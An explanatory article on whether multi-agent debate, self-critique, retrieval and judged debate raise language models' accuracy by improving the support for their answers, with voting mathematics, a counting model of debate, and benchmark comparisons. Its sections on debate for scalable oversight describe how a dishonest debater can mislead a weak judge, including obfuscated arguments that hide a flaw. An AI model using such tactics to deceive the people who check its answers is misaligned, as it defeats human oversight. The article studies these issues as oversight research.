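# Whether debate, self-critique and retrieval improve language models' answers by improving the reasons for them

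## The procedures, and what it means for reasons to support an answer

A language model writes text piece by piece, drawing each piece from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far. It can answer a question directly or first write out its reasoning, which is called a rationale. Because the drawing is partly random, asking the same question again can produce a different rationale and sometimes a different answer. Researchers have tried to get more correct answers from a model without retraining it by counting votes over repeated attempts, having copies of the model discuss the question, asking for a criticism of the first draft, supplying documents, or having two models argue in front of a judge. Most of these procedures produce more reasoning, but that reasoning is not necessarily better, and an improvement in the answer may not come from it.

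The question "In which present-day country is J. R. R. Tolkien's birthplace?" can illustrate all of the procedures. Researchers call this a two-hop question because the answer takes two facts, the first leading to the second. Tolkien was born in Bloemfontein, and Bloemfontein is in South Africa. The United Kingdom is a tempting wrong answer because Tolkien grew up around Birmingham and taught at Oxford.

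### How the procedures work

Majority voting is the simplest. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced it for written-out reasoning under the name self-consistency. The model answers the same question many times, each time with a fresh rationale. A script then picks out the final answers, throws the rationales away and returns the most frequent answer. For answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$ the output is

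$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a),$$

where the indicator is 1 when an attempt gave answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. The attempts never interact, so, as the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, they can all run in parallel. Suppose five attempts place Tolkien's birth in Bloemfontein, Cape Town, Johannesburg, Oxford and Birmingham. South Africa wins by three to two, although only one of the three attempts behind it has the right city.

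In multi-agent debate, the attempts do interact. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), several copies of a model first answer the question separately. Each copy then sees the others' answers and rationales and is asked to update its response. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds, and a vote settles any remaining disagreement. Here the copy that wrote "Oxford" would see "Bloemfontein" and "Cape Town" before it answered again. Nobody assigns the copies a side, so the procedure resembles a committee more than a debate. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead describes it as a kind of voting in which the models, rather than a vote count, combine the answers.

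Huang and colleagues gave the standard definition of intrinsic self-correction, or intrinsic self-critique, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer with no new information from outside. It takes three prompts: one to answer the question, one to review the answer and write feedback, and one to answer the question again given that feedback. In one of their review prompts, they tell the model to assume that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect". A model that wrote "Oxford, so the United Kingdom" has to find the mistake using the same stored information that produced it.

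Critique with external feedback keeps the three steps but adds an outside source to the second. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists code interpreters, search engines, human comments, stronger models and even the correct answers among the sources researchers have used. The kind of feedback affects whether errors in the reasons are caught. A checker that looks only at the final answer would accept "Cape Town, so South Africa", while one that checks each step, like the trained verifier in *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024), could flag the city.

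Retrieval brings in the outside source earlier, before the model answers. A search program selects passages that look relevant, such as the opening of a biography of Tolkien, and adds them to the prompt. The effects of retrieval and critique are easy to confuse in an experiment. If the model uses search for the revision but not for the first answer, the comparison measures how much the search engine helps and shows little about critique. Kamoi and colleagues call such designs unfair for testing critique, because the first answer could have used the same search engine.

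Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed judged debate for a different purpose, to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two models state their answers to a question, then take turns making short statements. Each tries only to win, and a judge decides which one did. Suppose one model answers South Africa and the other answers the United Kingdom because Tolkien grew up near Birmingham. The first replies that he moved there from Bloemfontein at the age of three. The second objects that Bloemfontein belonged to the Orange Free State in 1892, when Tolkien was an infant, and the first points out that the question asks about the present-day country. A judge who knows nothing about Tolkien can check that last point by rereading the question. The judge trusts the claim about Bloemfontein, assuming the opponent would have challenged it if it were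 false. The method therefore depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Later experimenters usually assign each debater an answer instead of letting it choose one. In the default set-up of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), two debaters argue for opposite answers over three rounds in front of a judge, typically a weaker model. On some tasks only the debaters can see the source article, and a tool checks whether the passages they quote appear in it.

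Consultancy is the control condition for judged debate. Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The judge hears one adviser, may ask questions, and then decides. The experimenter makes the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues also ran open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for whichever answer it would itself give. Consultancy is closer to ordinary use than debate is, because a user typically reviews one model's answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes.

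### The support relation

A rationale supports an answer when two conditions hold. The reasons in it are true, and they make the answer certain or more probable than it was without them. Write $R$ for the reasons, $A$ for the answer and $B$ for the background information. The second condition is then

$$P(A \mid R, B) > P(A \mid B),$$

with $P(A \mid R, B) = 1$ as the limiting case, where the reasons settle the matter. Raising a probability is a weaker thing than making it high. That Tolkien's father worked for a bank in southern Africa raises the probability of South Africa, but a careful person would want more before answering.

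Either of the two conditions can fail while the other holds. In "His birthplace was Cape Town, and Cape Town lies in South Africa", the inference is valid but the first premise is false. The statements in "*The Hobbit* appeared in 1937, and South Africa borders Namibia" are both true but irrelevant to the question. Formal theories of argument make the same distinction. Prakken, in *Modelling Support Relations between Arguments in Debates*, separates undermining, which attacks an argument's premises, from undercutting, which attacks the step from premises to conclusion. He also describes rebutting, which argues for the opposite conclusion. A rebuttal can show that something is wrong without identifying the fault, and much of the feedback models receive is of this kind.

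Support is easily confused with persuasiveness, which depends on the audience. Kenton and colleagues measure persuasiveness by how often the judge chooses a debater's answer. A fluent case for the United Kingdom may persuade a judge who knows Tolkien only as an Oxford professor but not one who has read a biography. Support doesn't vary with the judge, because it depends on whether the premises are true and how far they bear on the answer given a fixed body of information.

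Reasons can support an answer even if the answer doesn't depend on them. An answer depends on the stated reasons when the model gives it because of those reasons and would change it if they changed. Philosophers call this the basing relation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines as the relation between a belief and a reason for which someone holds it. The entry retells a case from Keith Lehrer in which a superstitious lawyer believes, because of a card reading, that his client is innocent of a murder. The lawyer later works out a complicated argument for the client's innocence and sees that it is sound, but the argument alone would never have convinced him. It supports his belief, but his belief doesn't depend on it. Lehrer thought the lawyer could still have knowledge, but Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing.

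A language model can be in the lawyer's position. It may have learned to associate Tolkien with South Africa during training, and write the sentence about Bloemfontein without relying on it for the answer. One test is to replace Bloemfontein with Cairo in the rationale and let the model finish. If it still answers South Africa, the answer probably didn't depend on the stated reason. The test follows what Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, calls the dispositional account, on which someone holds a belief for a reason if they are disposed to revise or drop the belief on losing that reason. The test has known weaknesses. An answer with two sufficient reasons survives the loss of either, so the model may give the same answer after the edit even if it had relied on the stated reason. An edit may also change the answer through a side effect, such as an odd tone, that is unrelated to the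 reason's content.

### Right and wrong answers, good and bad support

An answer is correct if it matches the facts, whether or not the reasons for it support it. Answers to the Tolkien question can be correct or incorrect, and supported or unsupported, in all four combinations.

| | Good support | Bad support |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer: South Africa | His birthplace was Bloemfontein, which lies in South Africa. | His birthplace was Cape Town, which lies in South Africa. |
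| Wrong answer: United Kingdom | He was an English writer who grew up around Birmingham; most such writers come from Britain. | His birthplace was Oxford, which lies in the United Kingdom. |

A benchmark that checks only the final answer gives full marks to the right answer reached by way of Cape Town, so accuracy scores hide the bad reason behind it. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, which maps philosophical definitions of knowledge onto language models, recall a classic example of this combination. A man mistakes a dog for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. A real sheep stands out of sight behind the dog, so his belief is true even though its ground is false. Bondy and Carter, in *Well-Founded Belief*, point out that bad reasons do not make a belief false. Relying on Cape Town causes practical trouble when somebody then asks for the province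 or the nearest airport.

The well-supported wrong answer is a case of ordinary bad luck. Every statement in that cell is true, and someone who knew nothing more would be sensible to say the United Kingdom. The statements stop supporting that answer once the fact about Bloemfontein is added. This can happen only where reasons make an answer probable rather than certain. Where true reasons make the answer certain, as in a complete and valid solution to an arithmetic problem, a wrong answer always means a fault somewhere in the rationale.

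### Other ways for accuracy to rise

Suppose that a procedure lifts a model's score. Better reasons are one possible cause, and there are at least five others.

Averaging over several attempts is the most familiar way to raise accuracy. If wrong attempts scatter over many answers while correct ones agree, a vote will favour the correct answer, and voting alone does raise accuracy. Agreement among several fairly independent attempts is itself a reason to believe an answer, regardless of the rationales given. Any procedure that ends in a vote has this benefit.

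Extra computation is a second cause of gains. Three copies that answer once and then go through two rounds of debate produce nine responses, so comparing them with a single attempt doesn't separate the effect of debate from that of extra computation. An equal-compute comparison gives the control the same number of model calls or tokens, in this case a vote over nine independent attempts. Extra computation may also produce better reasons, through longer and more careful working. The gain then comes from better support, but it isn't due to the exchange between copies.

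A hint that the first answer was wrong can also improve a revision. Some experimenters stop the critique loop as soon as the answer matches the correct label, so only wrong answers go back for revision. Suppose a model first gets 60 per cent right on a four-option test. If it learns which answers were wrong and picks at random among the three remaining options, it will on average correct a third of them and end at about 73 per cent, without having been given a reason for any answer. A user who asks "are you sure?" gives a weaker hint of the same kind. *Are You Sure?* (2023) treats such challenges as external feedback, although they need not contain any fact about the subject. If the challenge comes equally often after right and wrong answers, it gives no information about which answers are wrong, and a model that changes its answers in response will abandon right ones as well as wrong ones.

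Copies of a model in a debate may also change their answers through conformity. Suppose three of five copies are right and the other two join the majority. Average accuracy across the copies rises from 60 to 100 per cent, but the result of the vote stays the same. If three had been wrong, the same conformity would have lowered average accuracy from 40 per cent to zero. Du and colleagues remark that their models were rather "agreeable", and one of their printed examples, a problem about counting the gems in a chest, shows how hard it is to tell conformity from persuasion. One copy answers 225 and the other answers 595, which is right. After reading its partner's solution, the first copy corrects one quantity, makes a mistake in another and answers 560. A round later it writes that it agrees with its partner and answers 595, without redoing the sum. It may have been persuaded by its partner's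 working or may have merely conformed, and the transcript would look the same in either case.

Finally, a weaker model or a person may trust a stronger model. A judge who always accepts the adviser's answer without reading its reasons is right exactly as often as the adviser. If the adviser chooses its own answer and is right 80 per cent of the time, the judge also scores 80 per cent. In consultancy, the experimenter assigns the adviser the wrong side half the time, so the same judge scores 50 per cent, no better than guessing between the two sides. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes consultancy as a setting that may induce automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's advice without checking it.

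### The claim in a strong and a weak form

The idea that these procedures work by improving reasons has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, debate, critique and retrieval are valuable only because they give answers better support. A single procedure that reliably produced more right answers without changing the support for them would refute this, and majority voting seems to be one. A defender can reply that agreement is itself a reason, or that accuracy without reasons is not the kind of value at issue. Philosophers dispute whether a procedure can justify an answer on its own.

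The weak form of the claim accepts that majority voting can improve answers without improving the reasons for them, but holds that any lasting gain beyond voting comes from better support. A gain is lasting if it remains when the procedure is compared with a vote that uses the same compute, when nobody hints at which answers are wrong, when the majority is no longer reliably right, and when the stronger adviser sometimes argues for a falsehood. The weak form predicts that such gains will appear where rationales acquire truer premises or sounder steps and the answers depend on them, and will disappear where either condition fails. A procedure that kept beating an equal-compute vote under those controls, with rationales no better supported than before, would refute it. Accuracy figures alone cannot establish such a case because they don't measure how well the rationales are supported or whether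 the answers depend on them.

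## Mathematical models of when exchanging answers or arguments can help

In theory, whether an exchange between models can beat a vote depends on what the participants can use from one another's messages. If they use only the answer each peer gave, discussion adds nothing on average. But debate can in principle settle questions far beyond the judge's own ability if the judge can check a single disputed step in an argument. Both results are mathematical and rest on assumptions that real language models only partly meet.

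### Why voting works

Suppose five copies of a model answer a two-option question independently, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right. The vote is right when at least three copies are, which has probability

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.$$

So the group is right about 68 per cent of the time, although no member is right more than 60 per cent of the time. With 101 copies, the group's accuracy rises to about 98 per cent.

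Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, extend this to questions with $K$ possible answers. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the most popular wrong one. They prove that with $N > K/\Delta^2$ voters,

$$P(\text{vote is wrong}) \le e^{-\left(\Delta\sqrt{N/K}\, - \,1\right)^2}.$$

The right answer needs only more votes than any rival, not a majority. The bound is of little use for small groups, where the direct sum is a better guide. In the example above $\Delta$ is 0.2, so the theorem applies only beyond 50 voters. A second bound holds for any number of voters, but its lower limit on five voters' chance of being right is below 10 per cent.

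This all assumes that the right answer is the one the model is most likely to give to each question. Copies of one model share their training and so their misconceptions. If each copy has only a 40 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, a majority vote of five is right 32 per cent of the time. On a test where the model has a 90 per cent chance on half the questions and a 30 per cent chance on the rest, single attempts average 60 per cent and the vote averages about 58.

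### Debate as counting

Choi and colleagues then add discussion to the same set-up. Each agent (a participating copy of the model) has a weight for every possible answer. To respond, it draws a probability for each answer from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over sets of probabilities) with those weights, then draws an answer using these probabilities. The first draw represents the model's uncertainty and the second the randomness of text generation. Averaged over both draws, the chance of an answer is its share of the total weight. If all five agents start with weight 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, each initially has a three-fifths chance of answering correctly.

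The agent next reads the responses of its neighbours, meaning the agents it can see, itself included. For each neighbour that gave answer $k$ it adds one to the weight of $k$:

$$\alpha_{\text{new}}^{(k)} = \alpha_{\text{old}}^{(k)} + c^{(k)},$$

where $c^{(k)}$ is the number of neighbours who chose $k$. If four of the five agents were right, the weights go from 3 and 2 to 7 and 3, and belief in the right answer rises to 70 per cent. The possible outcomes of one round are:

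| Agents right in the first round | Probability | Belief in the right answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 30% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 40% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 50% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 60% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 70% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 80% |

The average of the last column, weighted by the probabilities, is exactly 60 per cent. Rises are slightly more common than falls, but the falls are larger. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value a martingale, and the second theorem of Choi and colleagues is that belief in the right answer is one, provided that an agent's neighbours on average believe in the right answer as strongly as it does. The proof is short. Let $p$ be the agent's belief, $W$ its total weight and $n$ the number of neighbours. On average $np$ neighbours give the right answer, so the expected new belief is

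$$\frac{Wp + np}{W + n} = p.$$

The theorem covers each agent's belief but not the final vote. In the example, a vote after one round of discussion is right 66.7 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a vote before any discussion, which is right 68.3 per cent of the time. The agents have all shifted in the same direction, so their errors are no longer independent. When beliefs start at 40 per cent, one round of discussion raises the vote's accuracy slightly, from 31.7 to 33.3 per cent.

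The result depends on the update rule, which uses only the counts. In the question about Tolkien's birthplace, a message adds one to the count for South Africa whether it argues from Bloemfontein, argues from Cape Town or gives no argument. Because the counts come from beliefs the agents already hold, reading them changes each agent's beliefs but gives it no new information on average. The model therefore assumes that better reasons bring no gain, so the theorem is not evidence that arguments are useless. Choi and colleagues suggest that a measure of similarity between rationales could replace the count on open-ended tasks, but that would still measure agreement rather than truth.

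A less obvious premise is that agents answer in proportion to their beliefs. An agent that always switched to the majority answer would be right 68 per cent of the time in the example, so counting answers can make an individual agent as accurate as the vote. It can't make the agent more accurate than that, because the agent has no information besides the count.

The condition on neighbours holds when identical agents all see one another, when each agent sees only itself, and when identical agents talk in closed groups. It can fail in other arrangements. For example, if three agents are in a line, each with weights 1 and 1, and only the first answers correctly, their beliefs in the right answer become 50, 40 and 25 per cent. The middle agent's neighbours then average 38 per cent, below its own 40, so its expected belief falls.

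### How far real models fit the counting model

Some evidence favours the counting picture. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports tests on a small open model in which a peer's answer alone was enough to pull an agent towards it. On questions of verifiable knowledge, whenever debate changed an agent's answer, the change was already settled once the agent had read its peers' responses, before it wrote anything. The new answer therefore could not have depended on the agent's new rationale, which came later, though it may have depended on the peers' arguments, which the agent had already read.

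Other evidence suggests that the content of the arguments matters. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) used a separate model to grade the reasoning in debates over logic problems. Agents that followed valid arguments ended up correct more than 90 per cent of the time. For all but one of the models, agents that didn't were correct less than 55 per cent of the time. Agents that only counted answers would show no such difference. The size of the gap is uncertain, though, since a grader may rate an argument as valid partly because its conclusion is right.

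Choi and colleagues also tracked the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds. It stayed nearly flat on most of their benchmarks, as the theorem predicts. On the 126 formal logic questions, however, one model's accuracy fell steadily from 49 to 40 per cent in a fully connected debate of identical agents, where the theorem should hold. This looks more like a systematic decline than random noise.

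*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds to the counting rule a term for private critique, the agent's own assessment of what it has read. Suppose that in the five-agent example each agent's critique contributes five further units of weight. If three of them go to the right answer, the expected belief in it stays at 60 per cent (9 out of 15). If four do, it rises to 67 per cent, and if only two do, it drops to 53 per cent. Discussion then improves beliefs exactly when critique favours the truth more strongly than the agent already did. The theorem does not establish whether a given model's critique does this, so it has to be tested by experiment, and the paper proposes training models until it does.

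This looks like a mathematical version of the weak form of the claim about reasons, but the match is imperfect. An agent could also give more weight to peers who report high confidence. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) contains a proof that expected belief then rises, as long as confidence correlates with correctness. The gain would come from knowing which peers are reliable, even if nobody's reasons improved. Hu and colleagues model debate as inference about a hidden concept behind the question. According to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), they prove that debate can beat a majority vote in this model, under assumptions that include a correct answer being present at the start. Their result is compatible with the martingale theorem because the two rest on different assumptions about what an agent does with a message.

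### Counting corrections and subversions

A simple piece of accounting applies to any procedure that revises answers, whatever happens inside it. Let $p$ be the accuracy before revision. The correction rate $c$ is the share of initially wrong answers that the procedure turns right, and the subversion rate $s$ is the share of initially right answers that it turns wrong. Then

$$p_{\text{new}} = p + (1-p)c - ps.$$

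Suppose a model corrects a wrong answer with probability $c = 0.20$ and spoils a right one with probability $s = 0.05$. A model that starts at 50 per cent accuracy gains 10 points from corrections and loses 2.5 to subversions, a net gain of 7.5. A model that starts at 80 per cent gains four points and loses four. At 90 per cent, the procedure lowers accuracy because few wrong answers are left to fix, even though it is four times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The break-even accuracy is $c/(c+s)$. In the counting model of debate, gains and losses cancel on average at every starting accuracy.

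Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, work out what happens when a model revises repeatedly. They use the share of right answers kept, which is $1-s$, and the share of wrong answers corrected, a split they take from *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024). If both rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy after $t$ rounds is

$$p_t = p^* - (1-c-s)^t\,(p^* - p_0), \qquad p^* = \frac{c}{c+s}.$$

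With the rates above, a model that starts at 50 per cent accuracy rises to 57.5 after one round, 63.1 after two and 67.3 after three, and approaches 80. A model that starts at 90 declines towards 80 too. Yang and colleagues measured the rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, for eight models on eight datasets, and the predicted curves fitted well. They tested only revision without outside information. Constant rates are a strong assumption in general, because a procedure may fix the easy errors first and leave the hard ones.

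The two rates measure how a procedure changed the answers, but not why. Suppose that a model with a 60 per cent chance of answering a question correctly discards its answer and draws a new one. On average, it corrects 60 per cent of its wrong answers but loses 40 per cent of its right ones, so its accuracy stays at 60 per cent. An agent that adopts the majority answer of the group of five, without reading any reasons, has a correction rate of 47.5 per cent and a subversion rate of 17.9 per cent, for a gain of about eight points. A high correction rate, or even a net gain, is therefore weak evidence that the agents reasoned better.

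The accounting still helps locate a failure. In the debates that *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) analyses, most agents with wrong first answers kept them or moved to other wrong ones, and more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. So $ps$ exceeded $(1-p)c$, and debate lowered the agents' accuracy. Choi and colleagues set $s$ to zero by freezing any answer that matched the correct label. Accuracy was then well above that of the vote, but this method requires knowing the correct answers in advance.

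### A judge who can check one step

Irving and colleagues asked how hard a question a weak judge can answer with the help of strong debaters. They measured difficulty using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. Let $H$ be a judge who can carry out any polynomial-time computation, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question $q$. Alone, the judge can answer the problems in the class P. If one adviser may give the judge a solution $x$ to check, the judge can answer "yes" whenever some $x$ passes, written $\exists x\, H(q,x)$. This gives the class NP, which includes many puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to verify.

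A second debater can object, so the first needs a statement $x$ that holds up against every reply $y$, written $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$. Each further exchange adds another pair of quantifiers and may let debate solve harder problems. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Most researchers believe PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

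Their example of counting prime numbers shows how a dispute over a long computation can be narrowed to one step that a judge can check. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She must say how many lie in each half, and answers four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob knows that the upper half contains only 11 and 13, so he challenges her count of three. Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the count of two. She then claims one prime among 12 and 13 and one among 14 and 15. Bob challenges the claim about 14 and 15, so Alice must name the prime, and she picks 15. The judge notes that 15 is three times five and decides for Bob.

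The judge checked a few additions and one number. Each round halves the disputed range, so about 20 rounds suffice for a million numbers. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have found no false figure to trace. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge can do even less work. Any problem that this kind of debate can decide has a debate in which the number of places the judge inspects in the transcript grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

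Unlike in the counting model, the outcome here depends on the content of the arguments. The two debaters always cast one vote each, so the result depends on whether a particular statement is true. The complete reason for the answer is the whole tree of possible arguments and replies, but the judge sees only the single path that the debate follows. The judge therefore relies on the checked step and, as in the Tolkien debate, on the premise that the opponent would have attacked any false step elsewhere.

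The theorem secures this premise by giving the debaters unlimited computing power and assuming that they play optimally. It also assumes that the judge makes no mistake on the final step. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as only analogies, and they list ways in which people could fall short. One is belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion already seems true. If the judge holds a false belief that both debaters know to be false, a single line of argument may never reach that belief. They suggest more judges, better instructions or training, and leave the question of whether people are good enough to experiments.

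### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Even with a perfect judge, a dishonest debater can exploit the debaters' limited abilities by breaking a simple false claim into parts so that one part must be false but neither side can work out which. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) credits Beth Barnes with identifying the problem in 2020 and notes that it arose without prompting in earlier experiments.

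Their example again uses primes. Suppose $x$ is the product of two very large primes. The Miller-Rabin test quickly shows that $x$ is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a feasible time, and widely used encryption relies on that. Alice claims that $x$ is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor of $x$. Bob has run the test, so he knows that at least one of these claims is false. To win, he must identify a false one, which would require factoring $x$. If he guesses, Alice divides the chosen interval again and he is no better off.

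Bob could always find the false half in the counting game, but he can't find the error here, so his silence about a step no longer shows that the step is sound. An honest argument with many parts can look the same to the judge as a flawed one, because in both cases each step that anyone checks turns out fine and the opponent insists that there is an error somewhere.

One remedy, used in an earlier protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is to make the debaters write out the complete argument in steps a person could judge. An efficient honest debater can then win. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation may be far too long to write out in such steps, even when the AI system's own version of it is short.

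### Asking the opponent for probabilities

In the prover-estimator protocol, Bob only has to say how likely each part is to be true, rather than find the flaw.

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, states a probability for the claim. Alice receives a small reward if a random draw from Bob's probability agrees with her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the claim is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims that together would establish her answer.
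3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims jointly, so he can express views such as "exactly one of these is false". Alice, who has already committed herself, gains or loses according to how far his earlier probability differs from what the new ones imply.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2 on that subclaim.
5. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

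Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. His probability for the main claim is then zero, while his probability for each subclaim is 90 per cent. If Alice picks one and says that 90 is too low, she gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which has a nine in ten chance, and loses 0.9 if it is false. She therefore gains nothing on average, and Bob has rejected the argument without finding the flaw.

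But Bob could say the same about an honest argument. If all ten subclaims are true and Alice knows it, she earns only 0.1 by pointing out that his 90 per cent was too low, although he was completely wrong about the main claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making rewards grow from round to round, so that catching Bob late outweighs earlier losses, and by limiting their guarantee that an honest prover wins to stable arguments. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$.

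A chain of ten steps that must all hold has $\rho = 10$, because a 1 per cent doubt about each step can add up to a 10 per cent doubt about the whole chain. Arguments from many pieces of evidence are less sensitive to small doubts. In the paper's example, the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. Reversing that majority would require overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so $\rho$ is 4 however many studies there are.

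For a debate with $d$ levels of subclaims, an honest prover who can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average against any estimator. For every prover strategy, there is also an estimator strategy that limits the prover's average reward to about $1/\rho^{d+1}$ times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. This limit holds even when the argument is unstable, so instability doesn't help a false claim win, though it can make the protocol reject a true one.

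Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but their method of constructing him requires the true answers, so nobody can run it. Whether ordinary training would find such an estimator is an open question. The bound on his size contains a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is 64 for two and about a billion for ten. The results hold on average over many questions, so a judge can still be misled in a single debate. Systematic errors in human judgement also remain a problem. A July 2026 revision corrects the definition of stability because the main result in an earlier preprint was wrong.

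The protocol also requires more than support in the sense used here. A long mathematical proof with true premises and valid steps fully supports its conclusion, yet it may fail under the protocol if the estimator doubts every step a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write such proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each inference, and reserve debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

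## Multi-agent debate compared with voting

Du and colleagues made the original claim for multi-agent debate in 2023, reporting that debate among copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did better than a single copy on arithmetic, factual questions and biographies. They also reported a gain over majority voting, but their controls did not settle whether debate would still do better if both methods used the same number of responses. A vote with one answer per copy uses a third as many responses as a debate in which each copy revises twice.

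The scoring method affects the comparison too. A script extracts the final answer from each free-form response, and it sometimes marks a correct response wrong because it extracts the wrong text. Choi and colleagues tried two methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. With the script from Du and colleagues, single answers scored 66 per cent, the vote 67 and debate 75. When the prompt required the final answer in a fixed format, single answers scored 87, debate 89 and the vote 94. Du and colleagues used other models, so this doesn't prove that scoring errors produced their gains, but it makes their 2023 figures a poor basis for preferring debate to voting.

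Two re-evaluations followed in 2024. Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, in *Should We Be Going MAD?*, found that debate was no better than advanced single-agent methods and was very sensitive to its settings. Qineng Wang and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, found that one agent with a good prompt could sometimes do better than a multi-agent discussion.

### Five copies on seven benchmarks

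In their main experiments, Choi and colleagues separated the effect of voting from that of debate by having five copies of a model either vote on their first answers or debate for two, three or five rounds and then vote. The debates used three layouts. In the decentralised layout, every copy read all the others' responses. In the sparse layout, each copy read only some of them, and in the centralised layout, one copy read all the responses and wrote the update.

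Voting had the highest average score for both models. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.1 per cent alone, 73.8 in its best debate setting and 76.9 with voting. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.0, 69.9 and 72.4. Longer decentralised and sparse debates scored lower on average than two-round ones, and centralised debate did worse than a single copy of the model at every length. Debate had the advantage of more computation, since two rounds of decentralised debate take fifteen responses and the vote takes five.

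The benchmarks differ a good deal. The figures below are percentages, and "debate" means two rounds in the decentralised layout.

| Benchmark (number of questions) | Qwen alone | Qwen debate | Qwen vote | Llama alone | Llama debate | Llama vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions (100) | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K (300) | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 73.9 | 79.3 | 87.3 |
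| Professional medicine (272) | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 74.4 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
| Formal logic (126) | 49.1 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 37.9 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag, sentence completion (300) | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (300) | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 78.0 |
| HH-RLHF, picking the better reply (300) | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 44.4 | 52.3 | 49.7 |

For Qwen, the average overstates the advantage of voting. The vote leads this form of debate by 3.1 points, but the whole lead comes from the two arithmetic datasets. On the other five, debate averages 70.3 per cent and the vote 69.1. The difference is 16 questions in about 1,300, and half of those are in CommonsenseQA, so it is safest to call the two level. The formal logic result is even less certain, because another table in the paper gives 52.4 per cent for the same debate setting, which would put debate behind the vote.

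Qwen's copies also seem to get worse at arithmetic after discussing it. If the paper numbers its rounds from the first exchange, as its notation suggests, their individual accuracy fell after that exchange from 81 to 54 per cent on the arithmetic expressions and from 87 to 77 per cent on GSM8K. On the other five benchmarks it changed by less than two points. The counting model, in which discussion leaves expected belief unchanged, doesn't predict a loss of 27 points. One possible cause is the cap of 512 tokens (word pieces) on each response, since a copy that discusses four other solutions before redoing the sum may run out of room. In that case the loss comes from the set-up and is weak evidence about debate.

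Voting has a broader advantage with Llama. It beats debate on five of the seven benchmarks, by 1.7 to 8 points, and only two of those five are arithmetic.

Choi and colleagues also ran some smaller checks. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, voting and two-round decentralised debate scored within half a point of each other on GSM8K and HellaSwag. With three copies of GPT-4, one round of debate scored within a point of voting on each of four benchmarks. When they gave the copies different professional roles, debate scored 84.2 per cent on the medical questions and voting scored 82.4, a difference of five questions.

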